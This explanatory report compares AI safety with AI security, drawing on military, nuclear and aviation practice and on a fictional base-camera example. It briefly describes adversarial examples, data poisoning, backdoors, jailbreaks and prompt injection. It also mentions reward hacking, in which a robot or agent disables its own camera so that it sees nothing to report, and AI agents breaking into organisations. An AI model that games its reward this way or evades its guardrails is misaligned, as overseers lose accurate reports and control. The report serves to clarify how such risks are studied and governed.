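# AI security and AI safety: should protection against adversaries be a separate category?

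## What do safety and security mean when the system is an AI?

In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing an AI system from causing harm that no adversary intended. AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its functions against deliberate attack. Many researchers and governments also use "AI safety" more broadly, to include protection against attacks and criminal use. There is disagreement about whether AI security should be a separate field from AI safety, which affects who pays for protective work and who is responsible for failures.

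Suppose a military base puts a camera at its gate. The camera feeds a model, a program that has learned to recognise vehicles from thousands of labelled photographs, and the model is supposed to send a report to the guardroom whenever a vehicle approaches. One night a truck drives up in thick fog and no report arrives. A month later, on a clear afternoon, another truck drives up and again no report arrives, because somebody has painted a pattern on its side that makes the model mistake it for background. This example is fictional, but *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a paper on machine learning (ML), discusses similar cases, including intruder detectors that an attacker deceives and a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building.

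The fog is a hazard, a source of possible harm that involves no hostile intent. A worn sensor or a design error would also be a hazard. The person with the paint is a threat, an actor with the intent and the means to attack.

The gate camera's failure in the fog is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. If the training photographs all showed the gate in good weather, a foggy night produces pictures unlike any of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes this with two probability distributions, p₀ for training and p₁ for use. In the simplest version, which statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of pictures changes but the link between a picture x and the right answer y stays fixed, so that p₀(y|x) = p₁(y|x). A truck, for example, is still a truck in fog. According to the paper,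 a model in this position should still perform well most of the time, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can fall back on something cautious or call for a human. The gate camera does neither, and the second failure is arguably worse, because a guard who gets the message "visibility too poor to judge" can walk outside and look.

The painted truck is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Much of the research on such inputs allows the attacker to make only very small changes to an image, with their size measured by a mathematical norm. Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to look beyond that restriction, since someone who wants to get malicious software past a detector doesn't need to make it look almost identical to a harmless program. Likewise, the truck's paint can be obvious to a guard at the window and still keep the model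 from detecting the truck.

Unlike the fog, the painter can also adapt to changes in the model. If the base retrains it on photographs of the painted pattern, the painter may study the new version and come back with another pattern. An attacker who studies a defence and changes the attack to get round it is called an adaptive adversary.

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when its inputs change, so the word means little unless someone specifies the changes. A camera can be robust to fog but not to paint. Definitions differ on which changes count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes robustness as staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) expressly also includes deliberate attempts by malicious users to make the system act harmfully. A supplier who promises the base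 a "robust" camera could mean either.

The camera can also lead to harm when it misses nothing. If a clerk searches its records to learn when a colleague comes and goes, that is misuse, the deliberate use of a working AI system to harm others, even though nobody has attacked the model. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. A plain vehicle detector hardly has goals, so the term fits better if the base hands the gate to an AI agent, a system that takes actions with little supervision, and rewards it for keeping the list of unidentified vehicles short. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of mess and might disable its own vision so that it finds none. A gate agent could disable the camera for the same reason, which would again leave the log blank.

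### The two words in ordinary engineering

The words "safety" and "security" are much older than AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) summarises their usual meanings in engineering: safety means protecting people from unintentional harm, typically through designs that make accidental failure rare, and security means protecting them from intentional harm, such as attacks and unauthorised access.

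The daily work differs accordingly. According to *System Safety*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work on systems engineering, safety engineers identify hazards, look for their causes, predict how severe and how probable the results would be, and then remove the hazards or reduce the risk. SEBoK takes its definition of a hazard from MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for this work: a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" ending in death, injury or damage. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists autonomy and artificial intelligence among the things whose hazards engineers must assess. Fog at the gate fits the definition of a hazard. The painted truck fits less well because somebody planned it, although for the guards it was as unplanned as the fog.

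A security analysis starts instead from an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, the three elements Lin and colleagues list. In the gate example, the asset is the system's reporting of vehicles, the adversary is the person who paints the pattern, and the vulnerability is whatever in the model lets the pattern work. An analysis of how fog affects the system needs no adversary.

Information security, the branch that deals with data and computers, traditionally protects three properties:

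- Confidentiality: only people with permission can read the information.
- Integrity: nobody can corrupt the information or the system's workings without permission.
- Availability: the system works when its rightful users need it.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, show how attacks on AI can compromise integrity or confidentiality. Data poisoning, which means inserting bad examples into the training data, damages the integrity of that data. Adversarial examples damage the integrity of inference, the step at which a trained model turns an input into an answer. Getting a model to reveal private training data breaches confidentiality. Painting the truck is therefore an attack on integrity, even though the painter never touched the camera, the cable or the software. Copying the base's training photographs would breach confidentiality,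 and overloading the server would compromise availability. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes accountability as another essential component.

Lin and colleagues use the example of Alice sending Bob a message to explain why safety and security work should be kept apart even when both protect the same gate. Noise on the line may corrupt the message m, so Alice attaches a cyclic redundancy check, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he received, and if the results differ, he has detected an error. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can replace the message with m′, calculate CRC(m′), and send both. Bob's results then match, and he accepts the forgery. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Without the key,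 Eve cannot produce a matching code.

Noise and Eve both change the message, but the tool that catches noise does not protect against Eve. Lin and colleagues want to separate AI safety from AI security along the same line. It is less clear that AI has separate tools for the two problems, since a camera that has to capture whatever drives up has no obvious counterpart to the key k.

### How AI research came to use both words

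Early work on AI safety had little to do with attackers. Lin and colleagues trace it to worries in the mid-2000s about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's or broader. Safety then meant protecting humanity from a powerful machine whose behaviour had gone wrong, and the main topics were values and control.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applied the phrase "AI safety" to machine learning systems that engineers were already building. It covers accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. They set out five research problems: avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking (as when a robot disables its vision), overseeing a system when human judgement is impractical to consult often, exploring safely, and coping with distribution shift. Near the end, the paper lists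 security as a related topic, alongside privacy, fairness and abuse (its term for misuse), and defines it as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system. Under this division, the foggy night is a safety problem and the painted truck is a security problem, though Amodei and colleagues expected fruitful overlap between safety and the related topics.

CSET also defines AI safety narrowly, as research into the causes of unintended behaviour. It sorts the problems into robustness, assurance (whether human operators can analyse and understand the system) and specification (whether the system's behaviour matches the designer's intentions). But the narrow definition has been hard to keep to. One of the briefs in CSET's series on AI safety is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

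Five years after the accidents paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* widened safety to include deliberate attacks. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. The definition contains no condition about intent. Robustness covers both freak events and adversaries, while monitoring includes detecting malicious use and searching for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker plants during training. In their example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor admits an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Defence against cyberattacks comes under a separate heading, systemic safety. Qi and colleagues point out that some writers on the security side instead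 count AI safety as a part of AI security.

Governments mostly encountered the phrase "AI safety" in its broad sense. The *International AI Safety Report* series, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. As quoted by Lin and colleagues, the 2025 edition includes among the aims of safety keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to that edition from a system safety perspective, lists the malicious uses it covered, including fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, and biological and chemical attacks.

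The 2026 edition keeps the broad sense and puts it in the glossary, where Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system as its "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". A separate entry defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. "Hazard" covers any event or activity that could cause harm, so an attack would count as a hazard here, though not as the gate story uses the word.

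No entry in this glossary fits the painted truck well. The painter never operated the camera, so he or she did not misuse it. "Technical interference" is a strange description of paint on somebody's own truck. The robustness entry comes closest, but it refers to malicious users, and the painter is not a user. The wording suits chatbots better than cameras because the report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. A detector that only recognises vehicles is outside its scope.

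The same is true of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Its priorities for AI safety research include cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and defences against prompt injection, an attack that hijacks an AI agent with hidden instructions. Its glossary defines control, alignment and assurance, but not safety or security.

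Documents for companies and auditors tend to separate the terms again. Cisco's framework notes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define them inconsistently. It uses "security" for threats to the system and "safety" for whether the system's behaviour stays in line with human values. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), an auditing scheme, puts attacks and misuse in one category and unintentional failures in another, called reliability, on the grounds that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Intent is only one of several proposed tests for distinguishing safety from security. Official terms have also changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, became the AI Security Institute.

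Qi and colleagues describe how loose terms could do harm. Academics might call for regulation of "AI safety", assuming that the term includes attacks, while officials used to the narrow sense write rules about accidents. Both groups would believe they agreed, but no one would have addressed attacks.

The base commander could decree what "safety" and "security" mean, but would still have two blank logs to deal with. Safety engineers could handle the fog by testing the camera in bad weather and estimating how often it misses a vehicle. A security team could handle the paint by working out who might want to get in and what they would try next. Each group has training that the other lacks, but both would be working on the same model, and nobody could tell from a blank log which group to call until someone walked out to look at the truck. Does it help, then, to assign the two causes to different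 fields, with separate funding and leadership?

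## How do the military and the nuclear industry divide accidents from attacks?

Armed forces and nuclear operators must each protect their sites from both accidents and attacks, and both have distinguished between the two kinds of work. One US definition of force protection, the military term for measures that protect a force, covers hostile acts and expressly excludes accidents, weather and disease. This offers a precedent for separating AI security from AI safety, but several facts weaken it: the US definition no longer contains the exclusion, NATO defines the term differently, and the officers who command force protection also have to deal with the weather.

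### Force protection in American doctrine

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), which sets standard terms for all the US armed forces, defines force protection as preventive measures to mitigate hostile actions against the department's people and their families, resources, facilities and critical information. This covers measures against the painted truck at the gate but not against the fog, even though a hostile driver might choose a foggy night.

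The sentence about accidents comes from the glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Joint Operations* (10 September 2001), the main manual on how the American services fight together. Its definition of force protection excludes actions to "protect against accidents, weather, or disease", as well as actions to defeat the enemy. The Joint Chiefs seem to have been defining the limits of a job, and nothing in the entry suggests that they thought accidents mattered less. According to a note below the entry, the new wording would modify the dictionary's existing definition, so an earlier version may have set different limits.

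The Department of Defense removed the exclusion sometime between September 2001 and February 2016. Its November 2010 dictionary, as amended through February 2016, has only a reworded version of the first sentence (Department of Defense, 2010), and the 2021 edition has the same text.

An editor may have removed the exclusion simply to follow the dictionary's drafting rules. Under the rules in the 2021 edition, a definition should explain what a term means and leave out how or why anyone uses it. The 2001 entry broke that rule with a long passage about conserving the force's fighting potential for the decisive time and place. An editor who applied the rule would have cut nearly everything after the first sentence, including the exclusion. This is a guess, but it fits what remains. The surviving sentence still covers only hostile actions, so the exclusion roughly describes the current scope,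 although it is wrong to quote it as current doctrine.

Force protection emphasises enemies partly because of how the term arose. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Force Protection* (2019), the nearest term in common use before 1996 was "antiterrorism", which many people regarded as police work. That year, a truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia. The Air Force now treats force protection as the overall aim of all its programmes for defending against hostile actors, from intelligence to building design.

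### NATO's wider definition

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Force Protection* (2024) distinguishes hazards from threats but assigns both to one function, force protection. This function covers all measures that make people, facilities, equipment and operations less vulnerable to "threats and hazards", so that the force stays free to act and able to complete its mission. NATO considers hazards, such as disease and toxic industrial substances, to be part of every activity and every location. It judges a threat by such things as an adversary's capabilities, previous actions and hostile intentions.

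Some dangers are hard to classify even with both words available. NATO lists fratricide among the threats, although it is the accidental killing of soldiers by their own side.

NATO prescribes one process for managing all these risks. The staff establish the context, identify and analyse the risks, and decide which matter most. They then choose measures, prepare to respond if something goes wrong, and keep the results under review. Some measures work whatever the cause. For example, a force has to be able to resume its work after an attack, a hazard or a disaster, and a crew that can repair a cratered runway can probably repair a flooded one. Other measures make sense only against an adversary, because an adversary can be deterred and the weather can't. NATO expects good passive defences, which limit the damage an attack can do, to reduce an enemy's incentive to attack.

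The single process also affects how a commander spends money and labour. NATO assumes that commanders will rarely have the resources to address every risk, so they have to set priorities and keep each measure in proportion to the risk. A commander who lists threats and hazards together can weigh a likely outbreak of disease against an unlikely raid. If force protection covers only the raid, someone more senior has to make that comparison, after two separate staffs have each made the case for addressing their own risk.

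In practice, NATO's broad definition of force protection requires different professions to coordinate much more than it merges them. The force protection staff draw on a medical officer, a safety officer, a cyber operations officer, military police and others, and a senior officer coordinates the work. The separate disciplines often plan and carry out their own activities, while the force protection staff make sure that the overall plan includes them.

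Some members have agreed to the doctrine's definition but found it difficult to reorganise their units to carry it out. In the reservations recorded at the front of the doctrine, Finland says it has most of the elements but needs further study, planning and reorganisation because the standard is so comprehensive, and it gives no date for full implementation. Poland excludes the passage on military engineering because its engineers are not responsible for fire protection or maintaining infrastructure.

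The U.S. Air Force's position is between the two definitions. In its 2019 doctrine, it quotes the American joint definition, without the old exclusion, alongside NATO's and calls the comparison "instructive". It then counts force health protection, which it describes as including all measures for the health and safety of service members, as part of force protection. That covers much more than hostile actors, even though the same passage describes force protection as defence against them. In its combat support doctrine, the Air Force goes further and describes its method as an "integrated all hazards/all threats approach".

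This is untidy, but there is a practical reason for it. The U.S. Air Force wants all airmen to recognise and report chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, partly because these "may not always be preceded by a recognizable hostile incident". If twenty people on a base fall ill on the same morning, the cause could be a leaking tank, food poisoning or an enemy attack, and medics have to begin treatment before anybody knows which. The Air Force also wants those who gather intelligence for force protection to share information with medical staff, emergency managers and weather specialists, which suggests that it considers disease and weather relevant to the task.

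### Who handles the accidents, the weather and the disease?

When the Joint Chiefs left these out of force protection in 2001, other parts of the armed forces were already responsible for them. Military medical services deal with injuries, disease and occupational hazards as well as wounds. The Department of Defense dictionary has a separate entry for force health protection, which covers measures to prevent injury and illness and to protect the force from health hazards. System safety engineers look for dangerous faults in equipment. Weather forecasters warn units about fog.

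American doctrine also has a broader category that includes force protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Operations* (2006) made "protection" one of six joint functions, alongside others such as intelligence and sustainment. In its main sense, protection means preserving the effectiveness and survival of the people, equipment, facilities, information and infrastructure that a mission needs. The definition does not mention intent, so a warehouse fire caused by bad wiring could fall under protection even if it fell outside force protection.

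In a few places the dictionaries don't separate accidents from attacks. The Department of Defense has a programme in which veterinary or public health staff inspect food operations for both intentional and unintentional contamination. Its 2016 dictionary also uses one term for helping another country after a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incident, whether accidental or intentional. It would be wasteful to send separate inspectors to look for bacteria introduced by accident and bacteria introduced on purpose.

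These responsibilities all fall to the commander. The US Air Force calls force protection a task for "every commander at every level" and an inherent responsibility of command. Above the base level, a geographic combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces in a region of the world, has overall authority for force protection there. This officer can inspect sites, change and enforce protective measures, ask a unit's parent organisation to pay for improvements, and order people to leave at once if their safety requires it. Personnel under the protection of a US ambassador are an exception. Written agreements assign responsibility for protecting people to the commander or the ambassador, whichever is better placed to do it.

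NATO likewise makes commanders ultimately responsible for reducing the risks from both threats and hazards to an acceptable level. Under either system, the base commander with a blank log would still have to explain the missing report, even if fog were outside the scope of force protection. The forecasters, engineers and guards have separate jobs, but they all work for that commander. This is how doctrine says it should work, and armies do not always follow doctrine.

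### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

The civil nuclear industry separates accidents from attacks more clearly than the military does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for the industry, uses "nuclear safety" to mean keeping a plant in proper working condition, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. It uses "nuclear security" to mean preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts. Both are meant to protect people and the environment from radiation.

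States have negotiated separate treaties on nuclear safety and nuclear security. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires its members to report on the safety of their power plants and to let other members question the reports at regular meetings. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1980 and at first dealt mainly with material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended it to material used within a country and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The IAEA also publishes its safety standards and its security guidance in separate series. A single regulator can still oversee both, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at civil plants in the United States.

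The two groups also reason differently about what might go wrong. Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a failure will happen. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. That figure no longer holds if a saboteur disables both generators. Security planners therefore begin with a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers the plant must be able to stop, including their numbers, weapons, skills and any help from an insider.

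But natural events can also invalidate the calculation. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Cooling failed and three reactors melted down. The tsunami disabled several supposedly independent defences at once, much as a competent saboteur would have tried to do.

Fukushima also shows the danger of keeping security knowledge within the security community. After the attacks of September 2001, the American nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for terrorist attacks that caused explosions or fires and destroyed large parts of a site, with measures such as portable pumps to keep the fuel cool. It kept the details from the public but shared them with Japanese officials, who did not pass them on to the companies that ran the plants. In 2012 an investigating commission of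 Japan's parliament concluded that the accident, which was triggered by a tsunami, might have been preventable if the officials had passed the measures on and the plant's operator had adopted them.

There are good reasons for such secrecy. An operator who finds that a type of valve sticks should tell every other plant that uses it, but one who finds a gap in the fence should tell as few people as possible until it is closed. Safety knowledge therefore spread fairly easily through international reports and reviews, while security knowledge, which can reveal weaknesses to an attacker, mostly stayed with individual governments. As a result, the two communities developed different habits over time, and each had limited knowledge of the other's work.

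The IAEA now urges nuclear safety and security specialists to work more closely together. Its basic safety principles of 2006 already called for safety and security measures to be designed together, so that neither undermines the other. For instance, a locked steel door that delays an intruder can also delay a fire crew. World leaders made a similar appeal at the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, a year after Fukushima. The distinction remains, however, and safety and security have separate treaties and separate series of IAEA publications.

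### Aviation and the translation problem

Aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards for safety management and for security in separate annexes to the same convention. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates safety, while the Transportation Security Administration, created after the 2001 attacks, screens passengers. The division is harder to apply when nobody yet knows what happened. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, it could have been an accident or an attack, so the FBI looked for evidence of a bomb or missile while accident investigators examined the aircraft. The FBI closed its inquiry after 16 months without finding evidence of a crime. The accident investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely because of a short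 circuit.

The distinction between safety and security is hard to express in some languages. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Nuclear specialists work around this by adding the word "physical" in Russian translations when they mean security, and by using a narrower word, *anbao*, in Chinese ones. French has two words, but the nuclear industry uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, while aviation does the reverse.

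The two terms also overlap in AI. China's 2024 governance framework has "AI Safety" in its official English title, yet it covers adversarial attacks on models as well as accidents. A diplomat who wants to discuss AI safety now and AI security later may therefore be proposing a division for which the other side has no ordinary words. The division could still be valid, but negotiators would do better to name the events they have in mind, such as a stolen model or a failed sensor, because the distinction between the two terms may be lost in translation.

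### How much of this applies to AI?

The comparison is good evidence that protection against adversaries is a distinct function with its own skills. Armed forces employ counterintelligence staff and nuclear plants train guards because an enemy, unlike a natural hazard such as fog, has intentions that people can investigate and sometimes change. An organisation that runs an important AI system probably needs people who think full-time about who might attack it, as well as people who test it under difficult conditions that arise without an attacker.

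The military's 2001 definition worked as a division of labour because doctors, safety engineers and forecasters were already in place, with a commander above them all. It therefore doesn't support giving attacks to one team and leaving other hazards without an owner. A company that borrows the definition and sets up a well-staffed AI security team still has to decide who handles hazards that don't come from an adversary, and who can make the two teams cooperate. Cooperation may be harder to secure with AI than on a military base, since the developer of a model and the organisation that uses it often have no common superior.

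AI systems also differ technically from military bases, where fog and an enemy usually do damage in different ways. Repairing a fence that a saboteur has cut does nothing for helicopters grounded by fog, so the people responsible for each can work separately most of the time. In the gate camera, both the fog and the paint reach the model as a picture, and they may trigger the same flaw in what it has learned. Each team might then want to retrain the same model, and either could undo the other's work without noticing. The nuclear plant is a closer comparison, since a tsunami and a saboteur can both cause a meltdown by cutting off power to the cooling system.

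The nuclear rules on sharing information would also be difficult to apply. Suppose the base finds that its camera misses any vehicle with a certain mottled texture, which mud sometimes produces. The base should warn everyone who uses the same model if this is a safety problem, like the sticking valve, but if it is a security problem, like the gap in the fence, the base should keep quiet until the supplier has a fix, because the painter could learn from the warning what to paint. Since the same texture can come from mud or from the painter, classifying the problem as safety or security doesn't settle how many people should know about it.

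## By what test could a failure be assigned to safety or to security?

So far this report has treated the fog at the gate as a safety problem and the paint as a security problem, because somebody meant the paint to fool the camera. Intent is the most familiar way to tell the two apart. Researchers also look at what gets hurt, or at the kind of change that made the model fail, and some treat one field as part of the other. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a 2020 collection on hazardous industries, find that academic definitions mainly rely on two distinctions: whether anyone intended the harm, and whether the system harms its surroundings or the surroundings harm the system. The choice of test makes little difference in easy cases, but it matters a good deal for some common AI failures and for the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside organisations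 with no human attacker directing them.

### Intent

Lin and colleagues sort failures by intent. They define AI safety as the property of an AI system "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

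Lin and colleagues present many of their examples in pairs. If a medical model misreads an X-ray, the failure is a safety problem when a flaw in the image caused it and a security problem when an attacker caused it by poisoning the training data. Similarly, a self-driving car that can't see in a sudden downpour is unsafe, while one that follows a hacker's false GPS signal is insecure. The patient or passenger may suffer the same injury either way, but Lin and colleagues separate the cases because the remedies differ, just as Alice needed a checksum against noise and a keyed code against Eve.

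These two definitions leave a gap. The definition of safety concerns "unintended" harm, while the definition of security concerns "intentional" attacks on the system. Suppose a man asks a chatbot in plain words to help him write letters for a fraud, and it does. He intends the harm, so it falls outside safety. But he hasn't attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, so it is hard to call this a breach of security either.

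Lin and colleagues divide misuse between the two fields. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on it, they call this misuse in a safety context. If an attacker uses crafted instructions to get past a chatbot's filters and make it write malicious code, they call it misuse in a security context. But the user in the first example isn't trying to harm anybody, so the misuse isn't deliberate, and the attacker in the second has plainly attacked the model. Neither example settles how to classify a fraudster who simply asks the chatbot for fraud letters. Their summary of chatbot risks lists preventing intentional misuse under security and avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, so the letters could go under either.

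The person's intent also matters. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010), a French paper on computerised systems such as trains and aircraft, sorts faults into accidental physical faults, human faults without intent to harm, and human faults with intent to harm. The second category includes deliberate acts as well as mistakes. It covers a train driver who switches off an alarm because it keeps ringing, as well as a programmer who accidentally leaves a bug in the braking software. A saboteur who switches off the same alarm belongs in the third category because he intends harm.

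*The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022), a paper on European regulation, defines safety as freedom from accident or losses and security as freedom from adversarial failures. Under these definitions the two can overlap, since a crash is a loss whether a hacker or a worn brake caused it.

The difference between a deliberate act and an intention to harm matters for chatbots because so many people play with them. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area in which casual users give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or amusement. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting offensive messages in 2016. Some of those users probably wanted to do damage and others wanted to see what would happen, but they could all have typed the same words.

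### What gets hurt

Qi and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. In their account, safety focuses on preventing harm a system might do to the outside world, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a model producing toxic or misleading text or, in the longer term, an AI escaping human control. Security focuses on protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders.

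Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives a shorter version from Bloomfield and Rushby's work on assuring AI systems. In this version, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao uses the distinction to argue that Chinese computer scientists should adopt *anbao*, the nuclear specialists' word for security, but concedes that the distinction isn't a complete definition.

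This test of direction helps to explain an argument about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot past its guardrails (the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful answers). A standard demonstration makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb. Critics reply that the instructions are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak has put nobody in danger. Qi and colleagues accept that the harm to the outside world may be moderate at present. But they argue that the guardrail is itself something to protect, so an attacker who gets past it has caused a security failure even if the answer is useless. They expect the same failure to become more dangerous as models become more powerful.

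An incident can also begin as a security failure and become a safety failure, as when an attacker compromises a system and the system then injures somebody. Qi and colleagues place the origin under security and the injury under safety, so they consider security a precondition for safety in many cases. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer claims to have a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker who can install a false software update could defeat that claim. Reviewers who think only about hazards may check whether the list of hazards is complete without asking who can change the software.

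The short version of the test, taken literally, makes fog a security problem, because fog is part of the environment and stops the camera from working. Nobody in this debate wants that result. Qi and colleagues avoid it by writing that security protects against "malicious external actors", and Zhao avoids it by referring to threats in the environment. Both wordings make the test depend on intent again. Without them, the test doesn't distinguish fog from paint, since both impair the camera and leave the guards without a report.

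The answer also depends on where you draw the system's boundary. If the system is the camera and its model, a missing report harms the base, which lies outside. If the system is the whole base, including its guards and gate, the same missing report causes harm inside the system. Zhao argues for stating the boundary and asking whether people are using AI safely in a particular place, since "safe AI" means little in the abstract.

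*ISO 25010*, an international standard for software quality, defines safety as avoiding states that endanger human life, health, property or the environment, and it does not mention a cause. By that definition, the painted truck is as much a safety problem as the fog. The standard's account of security begins with attacks by malicious actors, but it includes integrity, which covers unauthorised changes to data "either by malicious action or computer error". A bug that wipes the gate log would therefore be a security failure even without an adversary, whereas Lin and colleagues would treat it as a safety matter.

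Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, tried to clarify the terms "safety" and "security" in critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines have to assess the same installation and may use the two words differently. They reviewed existing definitions and identified the main distinctions behind them. They then compared how the terms are used in the power grid, the nuclear industry and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the three.

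According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, their framework combines intent with direction and also allows for a system that harms itself. Two kinds of cause and three directions make six combinations, all of which could occur at the gate:

- The surroundings harm the system: somebody paints a truck to fool the camera, or fog blinds it.
- The system harms its surroundings: a clerk uses the camera to follow a colleague, or the model mistakes an ambulance for a hostile truck and the gate stays shut.
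- The system harms itself: a technician on the project plants a fault in the software, or the camera fills its own disk with pictures and stops recording.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet want people to state which combinations they mean by "security", preferably early in the design, because a misunderstanding at that stage wastes time and can leave a risk that nobody handles. This doesn't require deciding which combinations deserve the name. A nuclear engineer and a telecommunications engineer who disagree about whether the clerk is a security problem can still agree that he belongs in the second row.

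### The kind of disturbance

Researchers who test image recognition often look at what has happened to the picture. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 400 papers and distinguished adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks with crafted inputs, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain, snow, altered brightness or a distorted signal. DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification from 2020, makes much the same distinction.

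This extends easily to security and safety. Wang and colleagues note that researchers often treat robustness and security as equivalent, particularly when discussing attacks. Qi and colleagues take good performance on ordinary corruptions as a sign of better safety.

The division works well in a laboratory, where the testers made the disturbances themselves and know which kind they are studying. They also use different methods. For attacks, they commonly look for the smallest change that misleads the model, and for corruptions, they measure its performance on an agreed set of spoiled images. (The mathematics of the worst case and the average case comes later.)

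The guards have only the picture, and an accident and an attack can produce much the same one. DIN SPEC 92001-2 counts rotation as a form of corruption, but a camera's images will rotate whether its bracket slips or somebody bends it. A thief with a smoke machine can produce something close to fog, and a driver who has studied the model might cover a truck with real mud to fool it. To decide whether the smoke is a natural disturbance, the guards have to find out who made it, so the test depends on intent again.

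The picture can still be useful evidence. If engineers find a finely calculated pattern in it that would hardly ever arise by chance, they have good reason to suspect an attack even before they identify an attacker. Ordinary blur is much weaker evidence of the cause, since an attacker can use it too.

Not all standards and surveys separate the two kinds of disturbance. Wang and colleagues describe a draft ISO quality model for AI, ISO/IEC 25059, which defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Its examples include adversarial inputs alongside unfamiliar, biased and invalid ones. The draft classes robustness as part of reliability, while two other ISO documents class reliability as part of robustness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, pairs robustness with safety and privacy with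 system security, so a defence against painted trucks could fall under safety.

Disturbance is also the narrowest of the tests, because it applies only when something has changed the model's input. It cannot classify the theft of a model, or harm from a model that receives ordinary inputs and works as designed.

### One field inside the other

Some writers treat one field as part of the other rather than as its equal. In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection, Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers define safety as a condition in which negative effects on people's objectives are unlikely. Objectives are anything people want, need or try to keep. They define security as a condition in which *intentional* negative effects are unlikely.

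These definitions make security a subset of safety. Let H be the event that something harms people's objectives, and let I be the event that somebody harms them intentionally. Every case of I is also a case of H, so P(I) ≤ P(H). If P(H) is low, P(I) must be low too, so a base that is safe in this broad sense is also secure. But a base that no enemy can enter isn't necessarily safe, because it may still burn down by accident.

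*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also puts many security problems under safety, while Joseph Thacker, a writer on AI security whom Qi and colleagues cite, puts safety problems under security. A security team might find Thacker's arrangement natural, because attackers can use flaws that nobody planted. Lin and colleagues, who keep the fields separate, give the example of a model with a predictable bias, which somebody could exploit to spread targeted disinformation. Qi and colleagues report that Heidy Khlaaf would use three separate categories, for alignment, systems safety and security.

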